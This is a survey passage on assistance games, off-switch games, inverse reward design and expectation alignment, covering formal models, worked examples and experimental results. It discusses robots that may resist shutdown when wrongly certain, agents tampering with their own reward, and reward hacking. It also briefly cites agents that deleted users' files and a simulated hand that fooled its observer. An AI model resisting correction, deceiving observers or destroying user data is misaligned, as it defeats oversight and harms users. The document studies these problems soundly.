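*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two problems with using this method to build a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to seek coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward. The second, harder problem is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try the machine.

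### The game and the incentive to teach

The paper's solution is to treat the person and the robot as two players in one game, now usually called an assistance game:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of states, A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and θ ∈ Θ determines the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that both players receive. P₀ is the distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. Only the human sees θ. Both players know everything else, including the transition probabilities, and see the current state and each other's actions.

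Because the reward is shared, the human gains from teaching and the robot gains from learning, though the game doesn't explicitly reward either one. In an example from the paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

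Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ was below 0.5, act on the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02, and the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so teaching the robot gives the higher total once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.45.

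Such a game looks hard to solve because each player has to reason about the other's reasoning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this difficulty by introducing a hypothetical coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that names an action for every possible θ. The game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. The state is the pair (s, θ), and all the robot needs to remember from the past is its current belief about θ.

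With five human actions and ten possible rewards, the coordinator has 5^10, or almost ten million, rules to choose from. Malik and colleagues reduce the computation by an exponential factor, and their method also allows for a human who is not perfectly rational.

### When an agent gains by waiting

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a much smaller game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person's decision.

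Suppose an assistant is about to delete a folder to free disk space. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the user wants the folder gone, in which case deleting it has a value of 10, and a 20 per cent chance that the user needs it, in which case deleting it has a value of −30.

| Assistant's choice | User wants it gone (80%) | User needs it (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | −30 | 2 |
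| Propose and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting wins because the user will stop the deletion only if it is a mistake. If U is the value of the action to the user, and π^H(U) is the probability that the user lets it go ahead, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π^H(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

Here Δ is 8 − 2 = 6, so the assistant should ask as long as the question reduces the user's payoff by less than 6. If the user never makes mistakes, Δ cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

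But users make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth 8 − 14ε, which is still better than deleting at once unless ε is above 43 per cent. If the assistant is 99 per cent sure that the user wants the folder gone, deleting at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2ε, so the assistant will skip the question if the user is wrong more than 3 per cent of the time. An assistant that is certain will skip the question if the user has any chance of answering wrongly.

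Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. For example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But this is dangerous when the robot is wrongly certain about what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) comes to a similar conclusion for a game in which the human first signals their preferences to the robot. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

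### A stated reward as evidence

In an assistance game, nobody has written down the user's reward. More often, a designer has written one down but got it wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one, given the situations the designer had in mind.

Their designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The real world also contains lava, which the designer forgot. Let w̃ be the stated weights on each type of terrain, w* the true weights, and M̃ the training environment. The robot assumes that the designer chose w̃ with probability

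P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

where ξ is the path that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃, and φ(ξ) measures the features of that path, such as how much grass it crosses. A stated reward is therefore likely if it leads to truly good behaviour in training.

No training path crosses lava, so a true reward that makes lava disastrous fits the designer's choice just as well as one that makes it harmless. The robot therefore learns nothing about the lava weight. That uncertainty would not affect a robot that maximised expected reward, because it would simply act on the average weight. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had theirs plan for the worst case, by sampling plausible weights and choosing the path with

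max_ξ min_w w·φ(ξ).

In simulation, this robot mostly avoided lava, while a robot that took its reward literally drove across it. The first robot did so even when it had no category for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square, provided that the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise only the other terrains. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The classifier's output was also not a linear function of the 50 numbers, which made it harder for the first robot to infer what the true reward might be.

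Unlike the penalties described earlier, this method addresses side effects without requiring the robot to measure its impact on the world, but the robot does need to know where its designer tested it. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. They expected that robots would eventually have to ask the designer. The method also used only rewards that are linear in the features, and none of these may be close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of rewards for which the robot can carry out approximate Bayesian inference.

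### Teaching, and expecting to be taught

People don't plan like ideal game players, but they are good at teaching. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, used a model of teaching from cognitive science to describe the human player. Their human chooses actions with probability

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

where b is the robot's belief about θ and a_R is the robot's action. Q is the reward the team can expect, and it depends on b because a better-informed robot is more helpful. The human is therefore "pedagogic", choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot is "pragmatic", meaning that it expects this and uses π_H to interpret what it sees. Each side's behaviour depends on the other's, so the solution is a fixed point at which the two agree.

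In one kitchen example, a person wants soup but the robot assumes the goal is salad. Only salad needs spinach. The person acts the same way with both kinds of robot, at one point waiting instead of adding spinach. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't treat the wait as evidence that the person wants soup, and it fails. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup.

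With four recipes, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the standard method. With a much more erratic human, the pair succeeded 29 per cent of the time and the standard method 24 per cent. All the humans were simulated and followed the model that the robot assumed. There can also be more than one fixed point. If a red and a blue button are used to refer to a red and a blue object, using the blue button for the red object works as well as using it for the blue one, as long as both players use the same code.

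Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a literal robot can make it impossible for a person to get what they want. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a small tower. Shape A needs both blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. If the robot's prior probability for A is b, and the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot raises it to at most

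2b / (1 + b),

because this is the only good first move for A but one of two equally good moves for B. If b is 0.2, the probability rises only to a third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes B. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A.

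Some alignment researchers had objected that pragmatic robots do badly with people who are not trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control whether or not the model is accurate. Their example shows why this only partly answers the objection. With people who do teach, the pragmatic robot is always right. But suppose 20 per cent of people want A, the rest want B, and none of them think about what the robot will infer. Half of those who want B will start at the side, and the pragmatic robot will then build A, so it builds the right shape only 60 per cent of the time. The literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80 per cent of the time.

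### Who is ignorant of what

Assistance games and human-aware planning both model a person and an agent who know different things, but they make opposite assumptions about who knows what.

| | Assistance game | Human-aware planning |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks knowledge | The agent does not know the person's reward | The person may be wrong about the agent's actions and abilities |
| What both sides know | How actions work, and the current state | Usually the goal |
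| How the agent responds | It learns, asks or waits | It explains, or behaves as the person expects |
| Failure it can represent | The agent deletes a folder that the user needs | A good plan looks wrong to someone with an old map |
| Failure it cannot represent | An instruction rests on a false belief about the agent | A well-explained plan serves the wrong goal |

An assistance game is a natural model for the computer-use agents that deleted things after users asked for a "clean" result, because the users had not specified what they wanted to keep. It cannot model how the simulated hand fooled its observer by only seeming to grasp an object, because the human in the game sees the full state. Human-aware planning can represent the observer's mistake. It also includes an estimate of the person's goals, M^H_r, but its explanation methods take the agent's own goal as given, so they could justify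 a deletion to a user who never wanted it.

Neither standard assistance games nor standard human-aware planning fits the coding agent that deleted 48,000 files through a linked folder if, as seems likely, it misjudged what its command would do. Assistance games assume that both players know how actions work, and human-aware planning treats M^R as correct. The off-switch game can cover the deleted home directory because uncertainty about U can have any source, including doubt about what a directory contains, but the agent would have had to be in doubt.

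One line of work relaxes the assumption that people know how the world works. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues instead infer her reward R and her simplified picture of the world T̃ together, from P(R, T̃ | behaviour). In a maze version of the problem, their program identified the preferred goal where the standard method gave high confidence to the wrong goal, and its answers were closer to those of 100 human participants than the standard method's were.

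Alice has a false belief about the building, not about a robot. Planning researchers have since extended the idea to users whose stated objectives rest on false beliefs about the agent. The next section covers this extension.

### Three objections

The first objection is that the assistant's deference depends on its prior. If a programmer leaves out the possibility that the user needs the folder, the assistant is certain when it should be in doubt, and it has no reason to wait. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which errors in the set of possible rewards remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued that a safe system should still shut down when parts of its prior are wrong, as long as, say, one small verified module works correctly.

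One reply is to enlarge the set of possible rewards. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot whose model lacked relevant features of the reward was less obedient than it should have been, while irrelevant extra features made it more obedient. A richer model therefore tends to err on the safer side, but is not guaranteed to.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that can switch themselves off or tamper with their own reward. It proves that no single reward can make such agents meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every problem of this kind. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers the task only after the safety rewards have ruled out certain actions. Weld and Etzioni ranked safety above the user's goal in the same way in 1994.

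The second objection is that the robot's model of the human may be wrong, as in the block example. Researchers have mainly responded by basing the model on data from people, as the next part describes.

The third is computation time. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in general, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that their solution has the same problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid it for games in which each goal has a distinctive first move that carries no penalty for the human. Their algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

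*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preferences change. Even with ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms let the two players learn separately and, in the long run, earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant may do much better on ordinary tasks.

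### Assistance games at scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

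With PPO, the standard algorithm used in the SafeLife experiments, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even after several adjustments, it built only 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting the goal from choosing actions. Their neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search program uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess. This assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158.

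Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the human, using recordings of five people. After ten minutes, real people working alone had finished 80 per cent of a house. A model trained purely to maximise reward had finished 99 per cent, and the best model trained purely to imitate people had finished 41 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75 per cent, and they used it to train their final assistant.

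Real people also needed significantly fewer actions to build with that assistant than to build alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones. This is good evidence that a learned policy can play an assistance game with people, at least when the goals resemble those in its training data. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant trained on human preferences, because people would find it hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

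They suggested applying the same method to language models, with messages as actions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, did something similar without any training. Their program, REVOIR, asks a language model to propose and weigh several things the user might mean. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks a question only if

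V_ask > V_act,

where V_act is the expected value of acting now, and V_ask is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the cost of asking and answering. This is the folder calculation with a language model supplying the numbers.

In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct wrong answers. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions at higher reasoning effort.

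REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in the cooking tasks it had to ask all its questions before acting. Its users were language models. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing model may fail with real people, because the model covers only a narrow range of human behavior. REVOIR avoids this problem because it needs no training, but it still relies on a language model to predict how the user will answer.

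*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train coding assistants without human feedback. The assistant learns to make suggestions that give the programmer's next steps as much influence as possible, for example by writing the predictable parts and leaving the rest to the programmer. So far its developers have tested it only on competitive programming problems.

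## Expectation alignment: misspecified rewards traced to the user's beliefs about the agent

The human player in an assistance game knows exactly what the robot can do, but real users often do not, and this affects what they ask for. A user may leave something out of a request because they assume there is only one way to do the job. If they are wrong, the agent can follow the request exactly and still produce a result they did not want.

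Planning researchers could already represent such mistakes using M^R_h, the human's model of the agent. Sreedharan and Kambhampati wrote in *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*, a 2022 position paper for a NeurIPS workshop, that most work on value alignment sidelined the human or made unrealistic assumptions about how people interact with AI. They proposed restating the problem in terms of human-aware planning. Mechergui and Sreedharan worked this out for symbolic planning in *Goal Alignment* (2023), with the stated aim of bridging two "disparate research areas". A revised version appeared under the same title at AAAI in 2024.

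In model reconciliation, the agent uses M^R_h, the user's model of the agent, to work out why its plan looks wrong to the user, while in goal alignment it uses the same model to work out what the user was hoping for when they gave the instruction.

### A cup of tea and a ladder

Suppose a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest tea leaves are low-quality ones at the bottom of the cupboard, so the robot's easiest plan uses those. The user wanted good tea but didn't say so.

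Let G^H be the goal the user stated and G* the goal they really have, which includes everything in G^H and possibly more. D^R describes the robot's actions and I^R its starting state, and T(π, I^R, D^R) is the state that results from carrying out π. Mechergui and Sreedharan call G^H misaligned if there is a sequence of actions π for which

T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊇ G^H, but T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊉ G*.

One such sequence is enough, even if the robot would have picked a better one. The definition also leaves out the user's beliefs, so it covers a user who forgot to mention the leaves. The robot considers those beliefs when it tries to find out what is missing.

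The robot could ask the user, "Is that all you want?" Mechergui and Sreedharan expect this to fail, because people do not list things they cannot imagine going differently. Someone who orders tea does not add that it should be made with water, but could easily answer the question "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" The robot therefore needs to know which facts to ask about.

In the example, the user also gives the robot a plan: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves from the top and make the tea. The robot cannot climb ladders, which the user does not know. The plan is useless as a set of instructions, but the robot can still simulate it in the user's model. D^H and I^H are the parts of M^R_h that describe the actions and the starting state. If π^H is the user's plan, then

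G^H ⊆ G* ⊆ T(π^H, I^H, D^H).

The true goal must lie somewhere between what the user said and what the user thought the plan would achieve. If the robot can use another plan to achieve everything in the final state the user expected, it is certain to satisfy the user and does not need to ask anything. Here it cannot, because that state includes the robot having used the ladder.

To decide what to ask about, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the goal. The formula comes from Ramírez and Geffner's work on goal recognition:

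p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β |C(π^H) − C(π_f)|),

where π_f is the cheapest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and f. A fact gets a high score if wanting it would explain why the user's plan costs as much as it does. The user's plan has five steps. If making tea with the nearest leaves takes two, and β is 1, the scores are:

| Fact in the expected final state | Cheapest plan for tea plus this fact | Score before normalising |
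|---|---|---|
| Good leaves used | 5 | 1 |
| Ladder climbed | 5 | 1 |
| Ladder next to the cupboard | 4 | 0.37 |
| Tea contains water | 2 | 0.05 |

The good leaves and the ladder score equally, so the robot has to ask the user. Water scores lowest, although the user certainly wants it, because the formula only detects wishes that make a plan take more effort. This does no harm because the robot keeps every fact on its list until the user says that fact doesn't matter.

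The robot asks about one fact at a time, starting with the questions it expects to be most informative about whether the goal is achievable. It stops when the user insists on something it cannot do, or when it finds a plan that achieves everything the user has not ruled out. In the tea example, it can stop once the user says that the ladder is unimportant. The robot asked 4.2 questions on average before stopping, and never more than eight.

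Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 problems from five standard planning domains. They removed one item from each goal, and removed random preconditions and delete effects from the simulated user's model, so the user thought the robot could do more than it could. In 13 problems, the robot could achieve everything the user expected and asked nothing. In the other 12, it sometimes asked about nearly every fact, averaging 7.3 out of 8 in one block-stacking problem. The hardest rover problem took 29 questions, which is a lot when the goal is missing only one item.

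### What people expect and the rewards they write

In the work above, goals are sets of facts and every action has a predictable result. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to Markov decision processes, in which the user specifies a reward. It appeared at NeurIPS and is one of the few papers in either field to cite both Weld and Etzioni's safe planner and the assistance-game papers.

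They treat a reward as a tool. The user has some behaviour in mind and writes a reward that they think will produce it. To describe the behaviour, Mechergui and Sreedharan use the occupancy frequency of a state, which counts how often a policy visits it, with later visits counting for less:

x^π(s) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π).

An expectation is a limit on this number, written formally as a triple ⟨S_e, O, k⟩, where S_e is a set of states, O is one of the signs <, >, ≤, ≥ or =, and k is a number between 0 and 1. For example, ⟨{s}, =, 0⟩ means that the robot must never visit s, and ⟨{s}, >, 0⟩ means that it must have some chance of visiting s. The first form can express Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints by forbidding the states that violate them.

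Users could in principle list their expectations instead of specifying a reward. But the list might be very long, and they would probably leave out anything they thought impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

To connect the user's expectations to the reward, let E^H be the set of those expectations and P^H the planning function, which gives the policies the user thinks the agent might choose for a given model.

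- A reward R is human-sufficient if every policy in P^H(⟨D^H, R⟩) satisfies every expectation in E^H, judged in the user's model D^H.
- A human-sufficient reward R is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for ⟨D^R, R⟩ violates an expectation in E^H, judged in the robot's model D^R.

A misspecified reward is one that looks right to the user but goes wrong in practice. This can happen because the user is mistaken about what the robot's actions do or cannot work out which policy the reward will lead to. The designer in the inverse reward design example made a different mistake, because they forgot about lava but were not wrong about how the robot moves.

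### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases no reward is both human-sufficient and correctly specified. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, a or b. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot cannot act after that. The supervisor wants it to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one, but is mistaken about which switch leads to which state.

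| | Supervisor's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a | safe | unsafe |
| Switch b | unsafe | safe |

The robot earns rewards for taking actions, and it takes only one. A reward function therefore comes down to two numbers, r_a for pressing a and r_b for pressing b. The proof has three steps:

1. The supervisor will accept a reward only if they think it will make the robot press a, so a has to be optimal in the supervisor's model. This means that r_a ≥ r_b.
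2. The robot earns the same two numbers in its own model, so a is optimal there too.
3. In the robot's model, a leads to the unsafe state. Every reward the supervisor would accept is therefore misspecified.

A reward with r_b > r_a would send the robot to the safe state, but the supervisor would reject that reward as a mistake. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to look for the user's one "true" reward, as inverse reward design does. The expectations, however, mean the same thing in both models.

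The example is weaker than it looks because it depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward the robot for reaching the safe state instead, the same reward would work in both models, and the supervisor's confusion about the switches would not matter.

The theorem still holds despite this objection, but showing this takes a larger example. Suppose a person wants a robot to visit both the kitchen and the laundry, and can attach rewards only to places. The person believes that the robot reaches the kitchen first, where it can either stay for good or go on to the laundry for one step and then switch off. In fact, it reaches the laundry first, where it can either stay for good or go on to the kitchen for one step and then switch off. In both models, it can also switch off at the start. For the robot to visit both rooms in either model, one step in the laundry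 has to be worth more than staying in the kitchen in the person's model, and one step in the kitchen has to be worth more than staying in the laundry in the robot's model. Both can be true only if the rooms are worse than being switched off, in which case the robot would switch off at the start and visit neither.

The theorem also takes the person's beliefs as fixed. A robot that could explain itself, as in model reconciliation, could tell the supervisor which switch is which, and the supervisor could then write a reward that works. Expectation alignment is more useful when the robot cannot explain everything or does not know in advance which mistake will matter.

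### Finding out which states to ask about

The definitions cover many kinds of expectation, but the algorithm handles only forbidden and required states. It assumes that the robot knows D^H, and that the user expects the robot to follow some policy that is optimal in D^H but does not know which one. Since the user accepted the reward, all of those policies must satisfy the user's expectations. Therefore, no state that any of them visits can be forbidden, and only states that all of them visit can be required.

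A state is a candidate for being forbidden if no optimal policy in the user's model visits it, and a candidate for being required if all of them do. Inferring these candidates directly from the reward would be less reliable, because people give no reward or penalty to states they consider unreachable, and sometimes reward intermediate steps they do not care about.

The robot compiles the lists with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The variables x(s, a) are the frequencies with which the robot takes action a in state s. They describe a possible policy if none is negative and, for every state s,

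Σ_a x(s, a) = δ(s, s₀) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) · T(s | s′, a′).

The left side counts departures from s and the right side counts arrivals, with δ(s, s₀) equal to 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. If V* is the value of the best policy in the user's model, the condition Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) = V* restricts the search to optimal policies. The procedure is then:

1. For each state s_i, find the optimal policy in the user's model that visits s_i most. If even that policy never visits it, s_i might be forbidden.
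2. For each state s_i, look for an optimal policy in the user's model with Σ_a x(s_i, a) = 0. If there is none, s_i might be required.
3. Switch to the robot's model. Look for a policy that avoids every candidate on the first list and visits every candidate on the second. Each violation makes a variable d_i positive, and the program minimises the sum of these variables.
4. If the sum is 0, follow the policy. Otherwise, ask the user about the states with positive d_i: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" Turn each "yes" into a strict constraint, drop the state from the list after each "no", and go back to step 3.

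The paper gives the condition for visiting a required state as x(s_j) + d_j ≥ 0, which is always true. The intended condition is presumably > 0, but a working program would need a small positive threshold instead.

In the two-switch example, this procedure finds the right answer without asking any questions. In the supervisor's model, the optimal policy is to press a, which leads to the safe state, so the safe state might be required and the unsafe one might be forbidden. In the robot's own model, pressing b satisfies both conditions.

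In other cases, the robot needs to ask the user questions. Suppose a user rewards a robot for reaching an office and thinks the only way there is through the lobby, because the server room next to it is locked. In fact, the server room is open and the lobby is closed. The reward function doesn't penalize entering the server room, but none of the policies the user expected go through it, so it is on the list of states that might be forbidden. The lobby is on the list of states that might be required. The robot has to ask about both. If neither matters to the user, it goes through the server room. If the server room is off limits, the linear program has no solution, and the robot can conclude that it cannot do what the user wants.

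If the lobby were open, the robot would go that way without asking, even if the user would have welcomed a shortcut through the server room. The program in step 3 does not include the reward, so it does not look for a better route than the one the user had in mind. Goal alignment gave the robot more freedom, because the robot only had to match the expected outcome.

The procedure always ends, because in the worst case the robot asks about every state. An appendix relaxes the assumption that the user expects an optimal policy, so that the expected policy only has to be good. One list then has to include every state that at least one such policy avoids, and the other every state that at least one visits. Many states would be on both lists, and the robot would have to ask about each of them.

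### The experiment in five grid domains

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on small grids, using five random layouts for each of four grid sizes in every domain. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares. The user's model was wrong in a different way in each domain. In one, the user did not know about a moving walkway, and in others they were mistaken about obstacles, doors, puddles or the paths through a maze.

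For comparison, they used two existing methods. Minimax-regret querying chooses questions that limit how badly the agent could do in the worst case. It solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because the number of policies it had to consider grew exponentially. The other was a simplified version of inverse reward design, which gave a high reward to every state that might be required and a negative reward to every state that might be forbidden, and then maximised the total. These are the averages for the largest grid in each domain:

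| Domain | Grid | Questions asked | Time | Expectations broken by simplified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 s | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 s | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 s | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 s | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.4 |

Expectation alignment violated none of the user's expectations, but this was guaranteed because the program had the user's exact model and got its answers by looking up the true lists of forbidden and required states. The small number of questions it needed is more informative. In the walkway domain, the robot asked about 14 of the 121 squares in an 11 × 11 grid.

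The comparison with inverse reward design is not very informative. It used a simplified version of that method, without the worst-case planning that kept the original robot off the lava. The simplified version also could not ask questions, so the results may mostly show that asking helps. A fairer test would have let both methods ask the same number of questions.

A person would also have found some of the questions hard to answer. A square on a grid is easy to point to, but describing one state of a household robot might take hundreds of facts. Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that other forms of expectation might be more natural to ask about. They also do not cover errors in writing the reward down, such as bugs in its code.

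### Less knowledge of the user

The assumption that the robot knows the user's model is the hardest to defend, as it was for model reconciliation. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single model with a set of possible ones. In the paper's example, a tourist who has not heard of the metro asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and may have been looking forward to it.

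In each possible model, the program looks for bottlenecks, states that every route to the goal passes through. A user has no reason to request a bottleneck, so any of them could be an unstated subgoal. The program collects the bottlenecks from all the models and works out which combinations the robot can visit on its way to the goal. If the robot cannot visit them all, the program plans a series of questions meant to be as short as possible on average. The robot first asks about any bottleneck it cannot reach at all, because it would have to ask about it eventually.

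On three of the four kinds of 8 × 8 grid, the program needed about 3 questions, while a program that asked about every bottleneck needed nearly 12. It also took more than five minutes to prepare. Tulli and colleagues covered only places the user wants the robot to visit, not places to avoid, and left tests with people to future work.

In *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) change the environment instead of asking the user. They measure the difference between the final state the robot reaches and the one the user expected, and look for the smallest set of changes that reduces it. In the tea example, somebody could throw out the poor leaves.

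### Language models as the agent

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests goal alignment on language models. In its example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, assuming it will schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the current account, and the user has to pay overdraft fees.

The experiment used 500 planning problems. Each language model received the user's plan, both planning models and the incomplete goal, and had to name the complete goal. In a second round, it first wrote questions, which another language model answered on the user's behalf. The table shows how often two of the models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B, named exactly the right goal when the final prompt used the same wording in both rounds.

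| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Truck deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped a lot in block stacking, but Qwen did worse with them in the other four domains, even though the simulated user knew the true goal and often just listed it. The simulated user also made false statements, such as that the incomplete goal was complete. After reading the answers, the models were more likely to add goals the user did not have. Qwen did so in 36 per cent of its replies, up from 11 per cent.

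This task is harder than the one the planning algorithm solves. Several goals can fit the same plan, so no one could always pick the right goal without asking questions. The planning algorithm did not have to pick one, because it could achieve everything the user might want and ask only when that was impossible. The models tested were also fairly small open models, so their scores may be a poor guide to how stronger systems would do. Sikes and Sreedharan plan to test commercial models next.

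### Reception in machine learning

Sreedharan and his collaborators have done most of the follow-up work. Two broader papers on human values and AI, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) and *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025), cite *Goal Alignment*.

The term "expectation alignment" has since gained a second meaning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, use it for how well a chatbot's reply matches what the user hoped to get. They infer this from real conversations, using follow-up messages in which users correct or clarify their requests. They do not model what users believe about the chatbot, and they do not discuss Mechergui and Sreedharan in their review of related work.

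No version of expectation alignment appears to exist for deep reinforcement learning. Its linear programs need a variable for every action in every state, as well as the transition probabilities in both models. A game like SafeLife, with billions of states, is far too large for them. The idea of an expectation carries over more easily, since developers can run a learned policy many times and count how often it enters a forbidden state. But they would first have to know which states the user considers forbidden, and the algorithm's main purpose is to find that out.

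Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, took a different route to the same problem. They cite Mechergui and Sreedharan for a method that requires "knowledge of the human's MDP", and point out that this is not available in the environments they study. Their own method keeps the reward the user wrote and adds a learned correction:

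r̂(s, a, s′) = r_stated(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where g is a neural network. To train it, they compare runs of the agent with runs of a reference policy, and collect preferences between them. The training discourages changes to g where the stated reward already ranks the runs correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. On a set of benchmarks in which agents exploit flaws in their rewards, this matched or beat every alternative they tried, though a formula supplied the preferences instead of people.

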